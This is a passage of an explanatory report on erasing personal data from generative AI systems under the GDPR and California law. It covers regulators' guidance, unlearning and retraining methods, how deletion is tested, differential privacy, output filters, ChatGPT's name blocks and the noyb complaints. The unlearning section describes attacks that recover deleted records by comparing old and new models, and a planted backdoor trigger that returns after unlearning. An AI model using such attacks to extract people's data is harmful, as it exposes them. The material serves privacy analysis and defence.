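When retraining is disproportionate, "temporarily or definitively", the CNIL recommends output filters. The controller must demonstrate that the filters are effective and that users cannot get around them. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect personal data and replace it with pseudonyms to a blacklist of people who have asked for erasure, partly because gaps in the outputs could reveal who is on the list. It would rather providers avoided the need for retraining or filters by anonymising their training data or making sure that the finished model is anonymous.

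Shrishak reaches a similar ranking on technical grounds. Erasure has to remove both the training record and its influence on the model, and that influence is hard to isolate because each training update builds on all the earlier ones. Retraining works well for small models but takes a lot of computation for large ones. Exact unlearning reduces that computation by preparing for deletion before training starts. In one method, the developer splits the data into shards, trains on each separately, and later retrains only on the shard that contained the person's data. Approximate unlearning needs less computation, but it adjusts the model to reduce the data's estimated influence without deleting the data, and Shrishak considers its guarantees weak. Filters and similar changes to outputs are easy to bypass, especially when users have the weights.

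Shrishak also describes a compromise for models trained with differential privacy, in which each person's data still has a small influence. The developer deletes a person's data from the training set when the request arrives, and retires the model once enough requests have accumulated to matter. This resembles the CNIL's batches, but the timing depends on the number of requests, so an early requester could wait a long time. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", which leaves little room for an open-ended wait.

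Handling erasure requests in batches can also affect people who made no request. Requests do not come evenly from all groups. Shrishak notes that minority groups suffer more when a developer removes data, so the developer should check the model's accuracy for each group afterwards. The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024) raised the same concern about requests from whole communities.

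Shrishak's report is useful as a technical explanation, but it is not binding. According to its project page, *AI*, it does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's position. Shrishak completed the project in March 2024 at the request of Germany's federal authority.

### Personal data scraped from the web

The newspaper article about the policyholder raises a different problem, because the developer of the base model probably collected it without her knowledge. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private companies that scrape the web for training data or reuse scraped datasets. They do not cover an organisation's own records, such as the insurer's emails. The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for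 AI*, 2026).

People cannot ask for erasure if they do not know that a developer has their data. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) describes two examples from the draft. A developer that collects twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers need not contact every author. A provider that fine-tunes a model on recent discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, with names and email addresses attached, should inform them individually. Even when individual notice is not necessary, the developer must publish a privacy notice. According to Reed Smith, the draft's good practices include letting people opt out before collection begins.

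The draft emphasises the time before training so heavily because, as the EDPB puts it, "once the model is trained, personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". This difficulty counts against a developer that relies on legitimate interest, the usual legal basis for scraping, and must show that people's rights do not override that interest. A developer that fails this test has processed the data unlawfully, which gives the person a ground for erasure. Safeguards such as opt-outs and measures against memorisation can shift the balance back in the developer's favour.

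Under the draft, the developer should filter out sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, before collection. It should delete any that is collected anyway as soon as it identifies it, including when a person asks. It should then test whether anyone can extract sensitive data from the model, filter the outputs and monitor them after release. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a possible future alternative to retraining, according to PPC Land.

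Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's critique, finds a gap in this reasoning. The draft borrows from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice applied the ban on processing sensitive data to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A search engine can remove a result about one person and show that it has done so, whereas a model's developer can only filter the model's answers. The critique is persuasive on this point, because counting filters as a reduction in the intrusion itself would give a developer credit for erasure it has not carried out.

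### The retrieval index, prompts and logs

The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) separates the retrieval system from the language model. Whether or not the model is anonymous, people have GDPR rights over personal data in the prompt, the output, the reference documents and the vector database (the DSK's term for the store of passages and embeddings). Controllers can generally fulfil erasure requests there, but the DSK considers the implementation of people's rights in language models "largely unsolved".

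To erase personal data from the index, the controller deletes the database entry and removes the data from the reference document. It can also apply ordinary retention periods to both. The CNIL says requests about a connected knowledge base should go to whoever added it.

The DSK does not treat retrieval as a fix for problems in the model. An unlawfully trained model remains unlawfully trained after it is connected to an index, and the embedding model that produces the index's vectors may also have learned personal data in training. Retrieval can still help at the design stage, because a smaller language model may be enough if the documents supply the facts, and a smaller model may memorise less.

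The insurer has given up part of this advantage by also fine-tuning the model on the emails. The DSK warns that a model may fall back on what it learned in training even when the documents contradict it. After the insurer deletes the policyholder's index entries, her emails could still influence answers through the weights. The DSK also generally assumes that one controller runs the whole system on its own premises, so its optimism does not necessarily apply to the copies at the insurer's host.

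In the UK too, the ICO applies people's rights, including the right to erasure, to user queries and generated outputs as well as to training and fine-tuning data. Its list does not mention retrieval indexes separately, but personal data in an index is still personal data.

Only the Bavarian guide deals with conversation logs. Guttenberg and colleagues write that recording inputs and outputs makes it easier for a controller to answer access requests. But the controller must tell users about the logs, treat them as personal data in their own right, and limit how long it keeps them, though the guide sets no specific period.

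### California's general rule

In California, a statute sets the deletion duty. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business to delete personal information it collected from the consumer, subject to exceptions, and to tell its service providers and contractors to delete it too. The same rule applies to training files, indexes and logs, and under AB 1008 it can also apply to models.

The act's regulations allow a business to permanently erase the information, deidentify it or aggregate it. A filter that leaves identifiable information in the weights does not fit any of these options well.

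### Where the authorities disagree

Regulators' guidance conflicts most clearly on filters. The CNIL lets a controller answer a request with a robust filter for as long as retraining remains disproportionate. Guttenberg and colleagues hold that a filter alone is not erasure. They say the controller must delete the data permanently or use a "deletion equivalent", which makes the data irreversibly unrecognisable so that nobody can process them further without unreasonable effort. If this is not yet technically possible, the controller may compensate with other measures, but only for a limited time. The ICO's position is closer to Bavaria's. It warns that filters "may not be sufficient" because they do not remove data from the model.

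The Bavarian position accepts effective access restrictions as a way to fulfil the deletion duty, although these also leave the data in place. Such restrictions can work for an index, where the controller can decide which staff may open which documents. The DSK points out that a controller cannot decide in the same way which users see which information a language model has learned.

The authorities also differ on whether the current GDPR lets a controller invoke disproportionate effort. The CNIL thinks the law is already flexible enough. In the DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), the German authorities acknowledge that fulfilling a request can take disproportionate effort, for example when it requires training a language model from scratch. They ask the EU legislator to consider safeguards that would protect people equally well by other means. The request suggests they are not confident that existing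 law already allows such substitutes.

The ICO draws a harsher conclusion for developers, warning that without effective tools for people to exercise their rights, the processing may be unlawful, depending on the organisation's legal basis. It found no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures that let people exercise those rights. In the 28 responses to its consultation, developers and industry bodies mainly argued that retraining was impractical and that filters should handle erasure, while civil society groups wanted developers to retrain non-compliant models.

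The insurer can avoid most of these conflicts for the fine-tuned model. It can delete the policyholder's emails from the index and the training file, filter answers about her until it next fine-tunes the model from the original base, and leave her emails out of that run. These steps don't remove the newspaper article from the base model, where the conflict over filters matters most.

In the table, "silent" means the authority's guidance on erasure in AI has no specific rule for the component. The general duty to erase personal data still applies to it.

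| Authority or law | Training data | Weights | Retrieval index | Prompts, outputs and logs | Caches and backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL | Delete, unless the controller cannot identify the person | Retrain if proportionate, otherwise use a robust filter | Erasure is technically possible | Filters for outputs; silent on logs | Silent |
| DSK | Silent | Largely unsolved | Delete the entry and the data in the source document | Rights apply to prompts and outputs; silent on logs | Silent |
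| Guttenberg and colleagues (Bavaria) | Whoever trained the model must act | Delete permanently or use an equivalent; a filter alone is not enough | Silent | Keep logs for a limited time | Silent |
| EDPB draft on scraping | Offer an opt-out; delete sensitive data on request | Test for extraction; retrain, or perhaps unlearn in future | Outside its scope | Filter and monitor outputs for sensitive data | Outside its scope |
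| ICO | Delete in most cases | Have a way to fulfil requests; a filter may not be enough | Silent | Rights apply to queries and outputs; silent on logs | Silent |
| California | Delete if collected from the consumer | Same rule, if the system can output the information | Same rule | Same rule | Same rule, but deletion from backups may wait |

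## Can one person's data be removed from trained weights?

One person's data can be removed from trained weights if the organisation that trained the model can train it again without that data. The insurer can probably do this for its fine-tuned model within hours. The developer of the base model would have to repeat a training run that covered much of the web. Researchers have proposed many methods that need less computation, but in tests in 2025 and 2026 these have repeatedly damaged the model, left the data recoverable, or both.

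### Finding one person in the weights

At each training step, the software takes a batch of passages and measures how badly the model predicts them. It then calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed. Finally, it moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch.

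If a training batch includes one of the policyholder's emails, the email changes the gradient, and every later training step builds on the result. Her contribution never exists as a separate quantity, so nobody can subtract it when she asks for her data to be deleted.

Some simpler models allow a person's data to be subtracted. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, built image classifiers whose trained layer depends on the data only through sums over the training images. To delete an image, they subtracted its share of the sums and recalculated the layer. The result matched full retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests they tried. But the version with hand-designed features classified only 49% of a standard set of small images correctly. Accuracy rose to 98% when they put the layer on top of a large pretrained network, but the deletion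 guarantee did not cover the data used to train that network.

A tester can check whether a language model assigns higher probability to true statements about a person than to false ones. *What Should LLMs Forget?* does this with sentences such as "Jane's profession is biologist". The test calculates the probability the model assigns to the sentence with the true value and with each of 100 values taken from other people. It then corrects for values that are likely for anyone according to the model, and for values that the model associates with similar-looking names. If the true value still ranks first, the fact is counted as memorised.

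The study covered 200 people from the public database Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. It tested five facts about each person (occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship) in eleven wordings, on 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. On a strict measure that requires consistency across wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known. When a fact counted as memorised if any one wording succeeded, the figure for the well-known group exceeded 80%. Larger models did not always hold more facts, but they showed higher confidence in those they held. One 24-billion-parameter model held none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, perhaps because its developer had filtered or deduplicated the training data.

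Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the results are weak evidence about someone as private as the policyholder. The tester must also already know the true answer, so the method can confirm that a model holds a suspected fact but cannot list everything the model holds about a person. A developer who receives only her name therefore has no facts to test.

Other auditors plant invented records in the training data and later check whether the model reveals them. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that only someone who controls the training can do this, and that the test measures a model's general tendency to leak, which may not answer one person's request. They also warn that attacking a model to find one person's data can expose other people's.

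### Retraining a small model and a large one

In full retraining, the developer goes back to the weights as they were before the model saw the person's records and trains again without those records, so nobody has to find the data in the weights. Researchers call a deletion exact if it produces the model that retraining would have produced. Because training involves random choices, this usually means that deletion and retraining must be equally likely to produce any given model.

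Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining, since no other method has a proven guarantee of removing their data. The CNIL allows the cost of retraining to count against requiring it. This disagreement hardly matters for the insurer's model, because fine-tuning is inexpensive.

Many companies fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the base model's weights stay fixed. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained adapters for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 records. Training took 186 steps, and retraining without 200 of the records took 150. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 4,000 questions and answers in about 29 minutes on a single graphics processor. The insurer may have a larger model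 and more emails, but it could still retrain regularly.

The 29-minute run processed at most about 10 million tokens. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from the open model OLMo-2-7B after it had trained on 2.2 trillion tokens. That model is several times larger and had processed more than 200,000 times as many tokens. Even a developer with ample money could not repeat such a run for every deletion request. If the developer did retrain, the insurer would have to fine-tune the new base model, because its existing model would still contain the old base.

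### Retraining only the affected part

Sharded training, or SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the models' predictions, for example by averaging them. To delete a person's records, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained them. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each one, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the affected slice.

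The result is exact because the other models were not trained on the data. With 20 equal shards, a request affecting one shard takes at most a twentieth of the compute of a full training run.

The saving shrinks when the developer handles requests in batches. Suppose there are S shards, and each of k requests affects one shard at random. A given shard escapes one request with probability 1 − 1/S and all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

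S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

If 50 deletion requests fall at random across 20 equal shards of the training data, they affect an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95^50), or about 18.5 shards. The developer has to redo about 92% of the training.

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain out of 20 | Shards to retrain out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 10 | 8.0 (40%) | 9.8 (5%) |
| 50 | 18.5 (92%) | 44.3 (22%) |
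| 100 | 19.9 (99%) | 78.8 (39%) |

Handling the 50 requests one at a time would take more computation, since 50 retrainings at a twentieth of a full run each add up to two and a half full runs. More shards reduce the retraining for each request, but each model then learns from less data. One person's data can also be in several shards. The insurer could put all of the policyholder's emails in one shard, but a neighbour's email that mentions her might be in another.

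Bhattacharjee and colleagues found SISA only 4 to 14 times faster than full retraining in their image experiments. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) consider SISA too computationally demanding to be practical for large language models. SISA's sharding makes more sense for adapters, where each part is small, though a small adapter may need so little compute that it can be retrained whole.

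### Replaying a recorded training run

Another exact method keeps a single model and records how it was trained. In Abdullah X's version, the developer has to save checkpoints and log, from the start of training, the random seed, the learning rate, which examples went into each small batch and when the software updated the weights.

When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the first training step that used the person's data and loads the last checkpoint from before that step. The developer then deletes the data from the training store and reruns the steps after that checkpoint as before, except that the software replaces each deleted example listed in the log with a dummy that has zero weight in the calculation.

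To test this, Abdullah X ran each deletion twice, once from the full data with the deleted examples neutralised and once from a store that no longer contained them. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the two runs produced bit-for-bit identical weights. They also matched for the Llama model after 400 of its 4,000 examples were deleted. The two runs shared most of their code, so the test could have missed a bug in the shared part.

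The method is often little faster than starting again. If m affected examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the developer must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. That is half the run for one example and about 95% for 20. Deleting a random 5% of the data from the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run. The method saves much more time when all the affected data came late in training, so a developer could put the data most likely to attract deletion requests at the end.

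The method requires a log made during training. Abdullah X tested it only on single processors with fixed software, while large base models train on thousands of processors. The log keeps the identifiers of deleted examples, so those identifiers should not reveal who the examples were about.

### Adjusting the finished weights

Approximate unlearning changes the trained weights directly. The developer needs the data to remove, called the forget set, and usually a sample of the data to keep, called the retain set.

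Gradient ascent is the simplest approach. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, which is high when the model finds a text improbable. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. In the general form set out by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, the developer looks for weights θ that give a low value of

J(θ) = −a × L_forget(θ) + b × L_retain(θ) + c × d(θ, θ₀).

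L_forget and L_retain are the average losses on the two sets, and d measures how far the weights have moved from the original weights θ₀. The numbers a, b and c set the balance between forgetting, keeping other abilities and staying close to θ₀.

The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. This is 0.7 when p is one half, 6.9 when p is one in a thousand, and has no upper limit as p approaches zero. Because the first term of J has a minus sign, the software can keep lowering J by making the forgotten text less probable, long after the model has stopped reproducing it. The policyholder's emails share nearly all their words with everyone else's, so this may also make the model worse at writing about water damage.

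Preference-style losses, such as negative preference optimisation (NPO), limit how far training lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten. They treat that text as a rejected answer and compare its probability under the new weights with its probability under the original ones. Once the text has become much less likely than before, making it even less likely barely reduces the loss.

Other methods change only selected weights. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues switch off each layer of the network in turn, measure how much this changes the loss on the data to forget, and update only the quarter of the layers with the largest effect. *Revisiting the Past* instead uses an earlier checkpoint to estimate how the unwanted documents changed the model, then subtracts that change from the final weights. This method worked with some checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier,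 but less well when the checkpoint was too far back.

All these methods need a complete forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates undoing the effect of particular examples from removing everything of the kind they represent. Undoing the effect of the policyholder's own emails may not be enough, because if a neighbour's email also describes her flooded kitchen, the model can still contain that information even after the effect of her emails is completely undone. Article 17 covers personal data about her whoever wrote it, so the insurer has to find the neighbour's passage before it applies any of these methods or fully retrains the model.

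### Testing whether the data has gone

Earlier benchmarks such as TOFU, which consists of questions about invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news and books, let researchers compare unlearning methods on the same data. But *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that many benchmarks reward a model for not revealing the data it was meant to forget in response to certain prompts, even though that data can still influence the model. Two studies from November 2026 examine what would count as better evidence of removal.

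Gulati and Wunder first tested the methods used to check whether a model has forgotten deleted records. A common method uses membership inference to compare the deleted records with records the model never saw. The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC near either 0 or 1 means the scores distinguish the two groups. Evaluators often take an AUC of 0.5, which means the scores do not distinguish them, as a sign of forgetting.

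Gulati and Wunder applied the test to models they had retrained without the deleted records, so the score should have been close to 0.5. With a collection of scientific abstracts, it was about 0.47. With a collection of books, it was 0.12 for one model and 0.26 for the other, apparently because the deleted and unseen books came from different populations. Those scores would wrongly suggest that retraining had failed. When the researchers used unseen books from the same source as the deleted ones, the second model's score rose to 0.52.

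They then tried three approximate methods on the abstracts: gradient ascent, NPO, and a method that trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on the retained data but not on the forgotten data. A model passed if it met all of these conditions at once:

- the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55;
- its loss on the forgotten records had moved at least half as far as retraining moved it, with little movement on the retained records;
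- its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen by no more than 10% on other data.

Retraining passed in all three runs, but none of the tested settings of the approximate methods did. Four gradient-ascent settings reached an average AUC near 0.5, but only by severely damaging the model, raising perplexity on the retained records about 13-fold in the mildest case and 49-million-fold in the worst. A regulator who saw only the AUC would have accepted these deletions as successful. The study covers small models and a limited set of settings, so other settings might pass.

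Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, asked whether a provider could give evidence that it had deleted data from a model. They compared the probabilities that the original and changed models gave each text. If the gap is large for the forgotten data and small for the rest, the provider can show that it treated the two differently. They tested eleven methods against four requirements: providing this evidence, forgetting the data, retaining the model's abilities and keeping outsiders from telling what the provider had removed. No method met all four.

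The researchers propose training the model further to widen the gap, then using the result as a detector. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects the draft if the gap suggests that it contains forgotten data. Scores for forgetting, evidence and leakage improved on average. But the provider has to keep running the weights it was asked to clean, so the method is closer to an output filter than to erasure. On the MUSE news data, average performance on retained material also fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The researchers warn against using the method for models with public weights.

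Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove more generally that no test of outputs alone can show that a network has lost the data. For any model, it is possible to build another with identical outputs that also contains all the old internal features, connected to the output by weights of zero. In one experiment, an edit to an image classifier seemed to remove a hidden trigger that attackers had planted, but the trigger returned after one to ten further training steps. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise reports that language models can appear to forget data while keeping it internally.

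An output test can still be useful to a company that never releases its weights. But under the EDPB's test, whether a model is anonymous also depends on what someone could extract directly from the weights, which output tests cannot measure.

The problem is worse for base models. Most of these experiments add data by fine-tuning and then try to remove it, so that researchers can use little compute to retrain a model without the data and compare the two. Nobody has a copy of the insurer's base model trained without the newspaper article. A developer can report that the model no longer repeats the article, but can't compare the model with one that never saw it. Gulati and Wunder explicitly limit their evidence to fine-tuning for this reason.

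### Later requests, further training and compression

A deletion that works at first may not last in a deployed model, because requests keep arriving and each approximate deletion starts from weights that earlier ones have altered. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues sent several models up to 300 successive deletion requests. Plain gradient ascent reduced Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to 24%, about what guessing would achieve. A comparable model retrained without the forgotten data scored 66%. On a test of school mathematics, the scores were 0% and 59%.

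NPO did less damage, with scores of 58% and 51%. The researchers' own method kept nearly all of both abilities (66% and 57%), partly by skipping passages that repeat earlier requests and by using a gentler method for data the model relies on heavily. The resulting model still behaved differently from the retrained one on the forgotten data, scoring 0.73 where 1 would be a match. A developer could therefore handle hundreds of requests this way without ruining a model, but could not claim to have matched retraining.

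Further training can also bring back unlearned facts. A test for this needs a comparison model, because any model can learn a fact it is taught. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, gives the same amount of related training to the unlearned model and to one that never saw the data. If the unlearned model consistently learns the facts faster than the other model, it probably still held some of the information. The insurer should run such a test if it ever relies on approximate unlearning, because it will want to fine-tune the model again.

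Companies often compress a model to save memory by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which takes four bits. Approximate unlearning tends to change many weights by tiny amounts, and rounding can cancel those changes. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that only 0.7% of the weights changed by one gradient-ascent method had moved by at least half a rounding step, compared with 0.9% for an NPO method. Most of the other weights would round to the same value as before, so the compressed model would be almost the same as a compressed copy of the original.

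A company that compresses its model can undo an earlier deletion of personal data, but compression does not remove memorised facts as readily. *What Should LLMs Forget?* found almost no difference in memorisation between full-precision and four-bit models.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that forgotten knowledge returned after compression with every gradient-based method tested. The methods that seemed to survive compression had hardly removed anything beforehand, lowering accuracy on the forgotten material by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Newer methods designed with compression in mind do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that little memorised text returned on MUSE after four-bit compression, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery. Developers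 can therefore reduce this problem, but they have to test each compressed version they release.

### What the old model reveals about the new one

Exact deletion avoids these problems because the new model was not trained on the data. But someone who has both the old and new models can compare them to infer what the developer removed.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned this into an attack. For each possible next token, the attacker multiplies the new model's probability by a power of the ratio between the old and new probabilities:

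score = p_new × (p_old / p_new)^w, with w greater than 1.

Suppose the old model gives "diabetes" and "asthma" each a 10% probability of being the next word in a patient's record. After retraining without that record, "asthma" stays at 10% and "diabetes" drops to 2%. With w = 2, "diabetes" scores 0.02 × (0.10/0.02)² = 0.5 and "asthma" scores 0.10 × (0.10/0.10)² = 0.1. Comparing the two models therefore suggests that the deleted record said "diabetes", which the old model alone could not show.

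Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage. For a small model, using the versions from before and after deletion recovered about twice as many passages on some benchmarks as using the old version alone. The gain was usually smaller for Llama 2 7B, whose old version already revealed more by itself. Wu and colleagues also recovered details from simulated medical records.

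Comparing the models from before and after a deletion can also reveal who asked for it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, an attacker with only the new model did no better than chance at identifying deleted records. With both models, the attacker's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.98 on most datasets. Deletion can also put people who made no request at risk. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can request their deletion and use the changes to reconstruct almost everyone else's data.

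These attacks are a serious concern for open models because old versions remain on other people's computers. The insurer has more control because it can withdraw the old adapter, and have the host delete its copy, when the new one goes into service. That also removes the more obvious danger of someone extracting the policyholder's data directly from the old adapter.

The best evidence of deletion comes from comparing the model before and after deletion. Gulati and Wunder measured how the loss on each record had changed and could rank deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly. Tiwary and colleagues also need the original model for their audit. But an insurer that keeps the old weights as proof is still keeping the person's data. The insurer could instead run the comparison promptly, record the results and the procedure, and then delete the old weights.

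### Limiting each person's influence before training

Differential privacy reduces the need for later removal by limiting what a model can learn from any one record. During training, the software calculates each record's gradient separately, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

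Formally, take two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record. For every set O of possible results, the training procedure A must satisfy

P(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less one record can change the result. The inequality also covers anything an attacker later does with the model. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining the policyholder's customer number from a model trained without the record that contains it. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, including the record raises the chance to at most about 7 in a million. If ε is 10, the limit is about 2%. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the values of ε and δ.

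The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the insurer sets ε to 1 for each email and the training file contains 20 of the customer's emails, the combined guarantee weakens to an ε of 20, which allows her data to multiply a probability by almost 500 million. The insurer should therefore treat all of one customer's emails as a single record. Even then, the guarantee does not cover what other customers wrote about her.

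Xu and colleagues note in their survey that differential privacy does not remove particular information when someone later requests it. But if the guarantee is strong enough to make the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer requires anything to be removed from the weights. Adding noise can also help hide the differences between an old and a new model, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' image tests, a noise-based deletion method scored 94.8%, compared with 96.2% for exact deletion.

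The insurer could use differential privacy the next time it fine-tunes. The developer of the base model would have needed to use it when training on the newspaper article. If several websites had copied the article, the developer would also have needed to treat all the copies as one record, because a guarantee that covers each copy separately weakens with every additional copy.

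## Can an output filter take the place of deletion?

If retraining costs too much, a company can leave the weights as they are and use an output filter to stop the system from revealing the personal data they contain. How well the filter protects people depends on how much it misses, how much it blocks by mistake, and who runs the model.

### Kinds of filter

A name block compares text with a list of names and stops the answer when it finds a match. It is fast and predictable, but it only matches letters, so it can't tell two people with the same name apart. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still producing it, so a block may cut the answer off mid-sentence.

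Masking doesn't need a list of people. The system uses named entity recognition to find names, places and dates in the answer, and replaces the personal details before the user sees them. "Anna Berg has diabetes" becomes "Person A has diabetes". If the answer also mentions that Person A is the only dentist in a village, her neighbours will still recognise her.

A classifier is a model that scores a whole text, for example on how likely it is to disclose a private person's health information. The system withholds any answer that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more disclosures but also blocks more harmless answers. A classifier can also check the prompt, which lets the system refuse before it generates an answer.

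An operator can also use the prompt to tell the model not to discuss someone. Nothing outside the model enforces this instruction, so it works only when the model follows it. It also puts the person's name into every prompt, and so into every log that records full prompts.

Some providers, including OpenAI, train their models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses. This training changes the weights, so it is not an output filter, but a model trained to withhold an address still differs from one that never learned it.

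| Filter | Where it acts | What it tends to miss | What it tends to block by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | Prompt or answer | Answers that describe the person without using the listed name | Answers about other people with the same name |
| Masking | Answer | Details that identify someone only in combination | Names the user has good reason to ask for |
| Classifier | Prompt, answer or both | Wordings and languages that were rare in its training data | Harmless text that resembles a disclosure |
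| Instruction | Inside the prompt | Anything the model produces despite the instruction | Related topics that the model avoids too broadly |

An output filter acts after the model has produced the data. If the insurer's application does the filtering, the host's log may still contain the unfiltered answer, and the insurer has to have that copy deleted separately.

### The names ChatGPT would not produce

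In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, and users soon found three more names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter. The names did not trigger the error in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. The filter was therefore part of the ChatGPT product, and the weights could still produce the names.

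OpenAI said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and it lifted that block within days. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

At least one hard-coded name block followed a legal threat. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed corporate misconduct. He gave the company 28 days, and within that time it agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Ars Technica, this may have been the first such block. ChatGPT had also invented a scandal about Jonathan Turley, but he said he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

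The block also affected people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Hundreds or even thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could keep ChatGPT from processing its pages by including a blocked name. For the people on the list, the filter removed far more than the false statements, including any discussion of a professor's published work.

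### Two complaints about false statements

Two complaints by the campaign group noyb also concern OpenAI's choice between blocking and correcting. The group filed the first with the Austrian data-protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

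OpenAI refused to correct or erase a man's date of birth, arguing that it could not correct the data, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). It could block data on prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking everything about him. This limitation comes from matching names. A classifier could look only for statements about his date of birth, though it would probably miss some.

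In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT invented a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) says that when he contacted OpenAI, it sent him a standard reply. The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggests a fine.

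By the time noyb filed this complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the web when users asked about people, and it no longer told the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this is not enough, because the false data may still be inside the system and the GDPR applies to data a company processes internally as much as to data it shares.

This argument is strong when a model has memorised a fact, but weaker when it has invented one. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinations do not reproduce errors in the training data, but are new content generated by the model. There may never have been a record of the murder story for OpenAI to delete, only weights that made such a story likely. But the conversation in which ChatGPT told the story is ordinary stored text. OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, as noyb points out, so the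 story could end up in a later model's training data. OpenAI can delete the conversation and keep it out of training without changing any existing model.

Jansen also asks whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen's story would probably count, because ChatGPT presented it as a news event with a date, a place and a prison sentence.

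Both complaints are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and neither has led to a decision. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that Schrems's case was not its responsibility alone, and the case reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of its cases, shows it still pending two years and five months after filing. In Holmen's case, noyb argued that Norway should decide because OpenAI's Irish office had no real say over the model, but the DPC had become the lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still lists the case as pending.

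### How to ask a provider

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a procedure for people who find their personal data in a chatbot's answers.

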